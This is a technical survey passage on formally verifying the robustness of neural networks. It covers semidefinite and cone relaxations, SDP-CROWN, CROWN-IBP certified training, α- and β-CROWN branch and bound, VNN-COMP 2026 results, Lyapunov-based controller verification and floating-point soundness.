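Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed a semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks in 2018. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, set out its construction. It starts from an exact description of ReLU by quadratic constraints:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge y,\qquad h(h-y)=0.$$

The last constraint forces $h$ to be either 0 or $y$. Next, we collect the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs in a vector $v$, and form the matrix $P=vv^\top$, which holds the product of every pair. Every constraint is linear in the entries of $P$. The only remaining difficult condition is that $P$ has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single vector with itself.

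The relaxation drops this condition and requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite, meaning that $w^\top P w\ge 0$ for every vector $w$. This still constrains the neurons jointly. For instance, the entry for the product of two neurons' outputs cannot exceed in absolute value the square root of the product of the entries for their squares. Separate triangles impose no such joint constraint, so every neuron can be at the top of its own triangle at once.

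A two-neuron example shows the difference. Let the output be $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with the inputs in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 around zero. The true minimum is $-\sqrt2\approx-1.41$, at $x_1=x_2=1/\sqrt2$. Each input ranges over $[-1,1]$, so each ReLU has the upper line $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12$, and CROWN obtains

$$-\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)-1\;\ge\;-1.71.$$

The LP does no better, because it bounds each ReLU from above with the same line. A semidefinite relaxation also constrains the squares of the variables. The squares of the inputs sum to at most 1, and a ReLU output is never larger in absolute value than its input, so the squares of the outputs also sum to at most 1. The sum of the outputs is then at most $\sqrt2$, which is the exact answer.

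Salman and colleagues note that the LP can be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation when a layer has only one neuron. Adding the LP's constraints to the semidefinite program removes this exception. The semidefinite relaxation's larger drawback is the computation it requires. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and they judge it impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

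SDP-CROWN brings part of this tightness into bound propagation for $\ell_2$ changes. Suppose that bound propagation has produced a linear lower bound $g^\top x+k$ on a weighted sum of ReLUs. SDP-CROWN keeps the coefficients $g$ and raises the constant $k$. For one layer of $n$ neurons and a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at zero, the two constants are

$$k_{\text{CROWN}}=-\rho\,\|\min(g,0)\|_1,\qquad k_{\text{SDP-CROWN}}=-\rho\,\|\min(g,0)\|_2,$$

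where the minimum applies to each entry. The $\ell_1$ norm of $n$ numbers can be up to $\sqrt n$ times their $\ell_2$ norm, so the new constant can be up to $\sqrt n$ times smaller in size. In the example, $g=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and the constant improves from −1 to −0.71, which turns the bound of −1.71 into the exact −1.41.

Chiu and colleagues prove that no better constant exists for this $g$ and this ball. For a ball centred elsewhere, the formula has one adjustable number per layer, which the algorithm tunes by gradient steps. Any positive value gives a valid bound. No theorem quantifies how much this tuning improves the bound in a deep network, so the evidence there is experimental.

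The experiments used 200 images per network and one graphics processor. The table gives the percentage of images that each method certified, with the average time per image. The attack column gives the percentage that survived an attack, and no sound verifier can certify a higher percentage. α-CROWN tunes CROWN's lower slopes, and β-CROWN adds branch and bound.

| Network and $\ell_2$ radius | Attack | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | α-CROWN | Operator norms |
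|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 36 (302 s) | 1.5 (1.2 s) | 29 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 (12 s) | 16 (257 s) | 0 (17 s) | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 24/255 | 52.5 | 43.5 (9 s) | 17.5 (146 s) | 6 (4.4 s) | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | 5 (289 s) | 2.5 (47 s) | 47.5 |

The large network has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for a full semidefinite program. A full program was feasible on the fully connected network. It certified 53 per cent of the images, almost all of those that survived the attack, but took about 18 minutes per image.

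Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to keep the product of its operator norms small, which made conditions unusually favorable for the old method in the operator-norm column, which multiplies those norms. Even so, its lead over β-CROWN on all three convolutional networks shows how much tightness bound propagation loses under $\ell_2$. The results don't show how the methods compare under $\ell_\infty$, where each input varies independently and the box that bound propagation assumes is the actual input region.

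For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, Maleki and colleagues propose a method between linear and semidefinite programming. They add product terms only for selected pairs of neurons or inputs, and impose the semidefinite condition on two-by-two blocks of the matrix instead of the whole matrix. Each block then needs only a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster. They report higher certified accuracy than the LP, with a small fraction of the computation semidefinite programming needs, and results competitive with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines the two CROWN extensions. They also run faster methods first and pass only the rival classes that remain unproved to slower ones. On a fully connected MNIST network, this matched the semidefinite verifier's certified accuracy and cut its average time by up to 86 per cent.

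### Intervals and CROWN-IBP

Training changes how these methods compare, because it can adapt the network to a particular bound. Certified training computes lower bounds on all the margins of a training image and evaluates the loss as if those were the actual margins. This gives an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change to the image could cause, which gradient descent then reduces. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst change an attack has found, which is only a lower limit on the worst-case loss.

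IBP suits this use because it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. It also trains better networks than its loose bounds would suggest. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that IBP training could beat training on linear relaxations by a wide margin in many settings.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that CROWN can certify much less of an IBP-trained network than IBP itself. On one such MNIST network at $\epsilon=0.3$, the verified error (the share of images not certified as correctly classified) was 10.7 per cent with IBP, 65.3 with CROWN and 97.8 with Wong and Kolter's method. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=2/255$, the three errors were much closer, at 58.8, 60.8 and 62.9 per cent respectively.

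IBP can give tighter bounds than CROWN for the same reason as in the worked example, where the line $y$ dropped below zero although a ReLU never does. The full LP avoids this problem because its triangle keeps $0\le h\le u$, so it is at least as tight as IBP for the same pre-activation bounds.

Pure IBP training starts with very loose bounds and often diverges. Linear relaxations give tighter bounds at that stage, but they are slow and seem to restrict the network too much later on. When the team trained a small MNIST network with a version of Wong and Kolter's method, the norm of one layer's weights stopped growing and then shrank as $\epsilon$ passed about 0.2, while the verified error rose. They conjecture that the method forces the weights to stay small and leaves the network too little capacity.

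CROWN-IBP uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute the pre-activation bounds for all hidden layers in a forward pass, then runs a single CROWN backward pass from the margins. This skips CROWN's separate backward passes from the hidden layers, which take up nearly all its time, and leaves only one row of coefficients per class to propagate. For $L$ layers of $n$ neurons and $n_L$ classes, the number of operations falls from about $L^2n^3$ to $Ln^2n_L$, or roughly that of $n_L$ ordinary passes through the network.

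The training loss uses a mixture of the two margin bounds,

$$(1-s)\,m_{\text{IBP}}+s\,m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}},$$

which is itself a valid lower bound for any $s$ between 0 and 1. As $\epsilon$ grows from zero to its full value, $s$ usually falls from 1 to 0. The tighter bound steadies the early phase, and IBP takes over once the network has adapted to it. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, $s$ stays at 1 throughout. A further term can add the ordinary loss on unchanged images, which trades some verified accuracy for standard accuracy.

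The table gives each method's lowest verified error on the largest architecture. For CROWN-IBP, it also gives the standard error of the network that achieved that result.

| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ radius | IBP, verified | CROWN-IBP, verified | CROWN-IBP, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% | 1.82% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% | 2.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% | 28.48% |
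| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% | 54.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% | 66.06% |

Gowal and colleagues' IBP figure for MNIST at 0.3 was slightly better, at 8.21 per cent. The largest gain is at 2/255, where CROWN-IBP also slightly beat the 46.11 per cent that Wong and colleagues had reached with linear relaxations. CROWN-IBP also did consistently better across a range of smaller architectures, whereas IBP without the ordinary loss term failed to converge on some of them when $\epsilon$ rose quickly. But training for certificates reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and at 8/255 the best CROWN-IBP network misclassified more than half of those in CIFAR-10.

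Later work moved away from tighter bounds in the training loss. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report that training on linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training on IBP. One explanation they cite, from Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

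The leading training methods for ReLU networks now combine the loss on an attacked image with the IBP loss. The combined loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but it restricts the network less, and a strong verifier can prove robustness after training. CROWN's descendants are often used for this verification.

Melis and colleagues replace the attack term with distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. An adversarially trained teacher computes scores for the clean image, and the student is trained to match those scores on the attacked image. An IBP term keeps the student certifiable. In their tests, matching the teacher's scores gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching its internal features.

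Gains of this kind are mostly at small radii. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), another distillation paper, omits CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from its comparison of recent progress because Lipschitz-based methods clearly lead there. These methods limit how fast a network's scores can change through its architecture or training. Many use the same operator norms that gave weak certificates for ordinary networks in 2018.

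## α-CROWN, β-CROWN and the verifiers of 2020 to 2026

The 2018 version of CROWN handles networks that are a plain stack of layers, but many modern networks have a different structure. Residual networks add a layer's input back to its output, and transformers multiply activations by one another. In 2020, Xu, Shi and colleagues released auto_LiRPA, a library that runs CROWN's backward pass on any network expressed as a computation graph, where each node is an elementary operation such as a sum, a product or a ReLU.

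### From layers to graphs

The library needs one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each operation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, list the rules for common operations. For a product $xy$, neither $x-l_x$ nor $y-l_y$ can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either, and

$$xy\;\ge\;l_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_x l_y.$$

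The pass starts with a coefficient of 1 at the output. At each node, it uses one of the two bounds depending on the coefficient's sign, as CROWN does, and sends the resulting coefficients back to the node's inputs. If a node feeds several others, the pass adds up the coefficients from all of them before continuing.

Adding the coefficients from different paths keeps track of dependencies that interval arithmetic loses. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x$ is never negative for $x$ between −1 and 1. If the ReLU's lower bound has slope 1, the ReLU passes back a coefficient of 1 and the direct path passes back −1. These cancel, so the lower bound is exactly 0, while IBP gives −1.

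The procedure visits the graph in the same order as backpropagation and takes about as long. Because it consists of ordinary matrix operations, a GPU can run it on thousands of queries at once.

### Slopes as variables

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced α-CROWN, which treats every lower slope $a$ as a variable and raises the final bound by gradient ascent, instead of choosing the slopes by rule. Every $a$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound is valid at whatever step the ascent stops. In the two-input example, α-CROWN would find slope 0 for the difference, where the least-area rule chose 1.

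*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved that the best slopes give exactly the LP minimum if the pre-activation bounds stay fixed. But α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes that produce the pre-activation bounds, and it can then give a tighter bound than an LP that keeps the pre-activation bounds fixed.

In the DeepPoly example, a second-layer neuron receives the sum $s$ of two ReLUs, and slope 1 in the first layer gives $s$ the bounds $[-2,3]$. Suppose the output is $s-\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, which is always 0 because $s$ is never negative. An LP that uses these bounds lets $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ be as large as $0.6(s+2)$, so its minimum is −1.2. Lowering the first-layer slopes to 0 raises the lower bound on $s$ to 0. The second-layer neuron is then always on, and the bound on the output is exactly 0.

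α-CROWN is still subject to the linear-programming barrier, because its bounds can be no tighter than those of the full LP that Salman and colleagues measured, which solves a separate LP for every inner bound. But they can be tighter than those of the LPs verifiers used in practice, which took their inner bounds from a single fast pass.

Optimising each hidden neuron's bounds separately would take too many variables, because each neuron would need its own copy of the slopes in all earlier layers. For $L$ layers of $d$ neurons, that is on the order of $L^2d^2$ slopes. Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share one copy, which reduces the number to about $L^2d$.

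### Splitting neurons with β-CROWN

Branch and bound removes the relaxation error that remains even with better slopes. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two cases, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. In each case, that neuron's ReLU is a straight line and needs no relaxation. If the bound for a case is positive, the case is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits that case on another neuron.

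A split also restricts the input. If a neuron that receives $x_1-x_2$ is on, then $x_1\ge x_2$. CROWN's backward pass cannot use this condition, so it minimises over the whole ball. Earlier verifiers therefore gave each case to an LP solver, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors.

β-CROWN puts the condition into the backward pass through a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\beta\ge 0$ attached to each split neuron. Suppose that neuron $r$, with input $y_r$, is on. Since $y_r\ge 0$ throughout the case, subtracting $\beta y_r$ from the margin $f$ can only lower it. Dropping the condition afterwards can only lower the minimum further, because it lets in more inputs:

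$$\min_{x\in B,\;y_r\ge 0} f(x)\;\ge\;\min_{x\in B,\;y_r\ge 0}\bigl(f(x)-\beta y_r\bigr)\;\ge\;\min_{x\in B}\bigl(f(x)-\beta y_r\bigr).$$

Here $B$ is the ball around the starting point. If the neuron is off, the method adds $\beta y_r$ instead.

The last expression is easy to compute. When the backward pass reaches neuron $r$, it has a coefficient $v_r$ for $y_r$. β-CROWN changes that coefficient to $v_r-\beta$ for an "on" split or $v_r+\beta$ for an "off" split, then continues to the input, where the usual norm formula gives the minimum. With $\beta=0$, the result is the CROWN bound. Every $\beta\ge 0$ gives a sound bound. With the slopes fixed, the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

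For instance, let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-x_2$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$. With the neuron on, the network computes $x_1-2x_2$. Its minimum over the whole square is −3, at $x_1=-1$, $x_2=1$, but at that point the neuron would be off. With $\beta=1$ the pass minimises

$$x_1-2x_2-(x_1-x_2)=-x_2\;\ge\;-1,$$

which is the true minimum for this case.

### Why splitting makes the method complete

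Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case, and so are the conditions that define the case, so no relaxation is left. By linear programming duality, the best multipliers then give the exact minimum. There are at most $2^n$ cases for $n$ unstable neurons, so the search ends, although it may take too long to be practical.

CROWN with branch and bound but without multipliers is not complete, because some combinations of splits contain no input at all. Take the earlier two-input network, where $y_1+y_2=x_2+2$, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)-0.5$. In the case where both neurons are off, CROWN's bound is −0.5, and there is nothing left to split. Yet $y_1+y_2$ is at least 1, so the two neurons can never be off together. β-CROWN adds $\beta(y_1+y_2)$, and the bound becomes $-0.5+\beta$, which grows without limit as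 $\beta$ rises. An unlimited bound means that the case is empty. (CROWN proves this particular output positive without splitting, but large searches run into many empty cases.)

The search can also stop early, because the lowest bound among the cases still open is valid for the whole query. β-CROWN can therefore be used as an incomplete verifier whose bound tightens the longer it runs.

### The 2021 experiments

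Wang and colleagues first tested β-CROWN as a complete verifier on three CIFAR-10 networks. They ran 100 queries on each network, with a limit of one hour per query. Each query had its own $\ell_\infty$ radius and target class. The table gives the average time and, in brackets, the share of queries that timed out.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR (LP solver) | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
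| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

Fast-and-Complete, the 2021 verifier from Xu, Zhang and colleagues, has no multipliers for the splits. BaDNB is another verifier for graphics processors. The competitors' developers reported their own times, so some of the difference may come from hardware.

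β-CROWN wins by bounding far more cases. With the same rule for choosing neurons as BaBSR, it examined about 510,000 cases per query on the Base network in 226 seconds, while BaBSR examined about 1,000 in 2,368 seconds. A better rule, which tries out a few promising splits and keeps the one that raises the bound most, cut the 226 seconds to 118.

The second set of experiments used β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier on adversarially trained networks, with 200 images per network. The table gives the percentage of images each method verified for four of the seven networks. SDP-FO is a semidefinite method, and PRIMA relaxes groups of neurons jointly. The last column gives the percentage of images that survived an attack.

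| Network and $\ell_\infty$ radius | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A, 0.3 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 2/255 | 35.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 2/255 | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix, 2/255 | 23.5 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 53.0 |

β-CROWN took between 6 and 50 seconds per image on these four networks, and SDP-FO more than 20 hours. On the MNIST network, splitting closed most of the gap between CROWN and the attack. On CNN-B, 18.5 per cent of the images remained undecided. These results are for $\ell_\infty$, and β-CROWN did much worse in Chiu and colleagues' $\ell_2$ tests.

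### Cutting planes and curved functions

GCP-CROWN (2022) adds cutting planes to the backward pass. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but that some points of the relaxation violate. It can involve several neurons at once, so it restores some of the dependencies between neurons that are lost when each neuron has its own triangle relaxation. Each inequality gets its own multiplier, as a split does in β-CROWN.

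BICCOS (2024) derives cutting planes from cases that the branch-and-bound search has already verified. If the verifier has proved the property for the case where one neuron is on and another is off, no counterexample can have that pattern. BICCOS then adds an inequality that excludes the pattern, which can tighten the bounds in the remaining cases.

GenBaB extends splitting to functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid, the sine and the product of two variables. It cuts a function's input range into parts and fits new bounding lines to each part. Each part of a sigmoid is still curved, so splitting reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

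These methods raise the lower bound on the margin. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026), a hybrid verifier built on β-CROWN, also lowers the upper bound. It searches for a low margin with a nonlinear program that describes each ReLU exactly, so every solution corresponds to a real input. If the search stops early, it returns an interval that contains the worst margin, which is more informative than "unknown".

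### VNN-COMP 2026

Most of this work contributes to one tool, α,β-CROWN. It first runs an attack, then a bound pass without splitting, and starts branch and bound only if neither settles the query. The tool won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, in 2021, 2025 and 2026.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules and results of the latest round. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. They rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The table shows the top four of the 13 listed tools, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that placed ninth.

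| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It produced about a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because several benchmarks leave out queries that plain CROWN can prove.

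The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines α-CROWN-style slope optimisation with branch and bound and several older techniques. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN beat second-placed NeuralSAT by 1,566.9 to 1,430.2 over 16 benchmarks in 2025. α,β-CROWN's average lead per benchmark fell from 8.5 points over NeuralSAT to 2.7 over Vibecheck.

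α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the regular queries and all 245 in the smaller extended track. The 94 per cent flatters the field a little, since almost a third of the regular queries come from one benchmark of small text classifiers with 128 hidden neurons. Of the 209 queries it did not solve correctly, 77 concern vision transformers with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries. Some of those allow changes to only a single pixel, though, so the size of the network says little about the difficulty of the proof.

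A new benchmark tests networks trained with recent certified methods. On one CIFAR-10 network at $\ell_\infty$ radius 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66 per cent of the test images, compared with 54 per cent for the best CROWN-IBP network in 2019. At 8/255 the figure rose only from 33 to 35 per cent. On a wider network at 2/255, the verifier left 14 per cent of the queries unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, so it is now the bottleneck for some networks.

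ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. The proofs may be correct, but nobody has checked them, so the result needs caution. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images on which an attack succeeded. The designers warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

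SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team designed, addresses this problem with counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on this benchmark. Tools are penalized for missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so the penalty does not establish that α,β-CROWN proved something false.

### Proofs over boxes of states

The same methods can verify controllers. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the input is the state of a physical system, such as a drone's position and speed, and the region is a box of states. The usual goal is to prove that the system returns to its resting point. To do so, engineers look for a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system moves.

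Let $g(x)$ be the state that follows $x$, and let $D$ be the box. The verifier has to prove, for every $x$ in $D$,

$$\bigl(V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ g(x)\in D\bigr)\quad\text{or}\quad V(x)\ge\rho,$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 and $\rho$ positive. Any state in the box with $V$ below $\rho$ then moves to another such state, where $V$ is smaller by at least the fraction $\kappa$. The system never leaves this set and approaches the resting point. The alternative $V(x)\ge\rho$ matters because $V$ often fails to fall near the edges of the box, and demanding that it fall everywhere would reject many good controllers.

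A state usually has only a few dimensions, so the verifier can split the box instead of the neurons. It splits along the dimension with the largest product of box width and linear-bound coefficient. A graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once.

For continuous-time systems, the condition involves the gradient of $V$. auto_LiRPA adds nodes to the graph to compute this gradient by the chain rule, then bounds them like any other nodes. The same method can check barrier functions, which certify that a system never leaves a safe set, and can enclose all the states the system might reach in the next step.

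On a VNN-COMP benchmark of this kind, for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 queries, while PyRAT settled eight. Such proofs hold for the equations in the computation graph. If the real aircraft behaves differently, the guarantee applies only to the extent that the proof allows for disturbances, which Li and colleagues model as extra bounded inputs. Proofs also commonly exclude a small region around the resting point, where $V$ is so close to zero that the inequality has almost no slack.

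### Real arithmetic and rounding

The main objection to these guarantees is that the proofs assume real arithmetic, while computers round. DeepPoly rounds its bounds outward to account for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation, and PyRAT's developers say their tool is also sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. But a correct proof about the network in real arithmetic can still fail to hold for the deployed network, whose scores depend slightly on the hardware and the order of the additions.

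At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of incorrect answers from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. The proofs newly counted as incorrect may still be valid, since a property can hold by less than one millionth.

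That ambiguity led the organisers to change the rules for 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the constraints changes the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of the same software. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool gets its points and the counterexample overrules any claimed proof. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but other tools' proofs stand.

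The new rule makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but it does not settle which verdict is right very close to the boundary, because the reference run also rounds and another machine might give a different answer. The competition still does not check claimed proofs unless a counterexample turns up. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs along with their answers, and several groups are already working on how to generate them.
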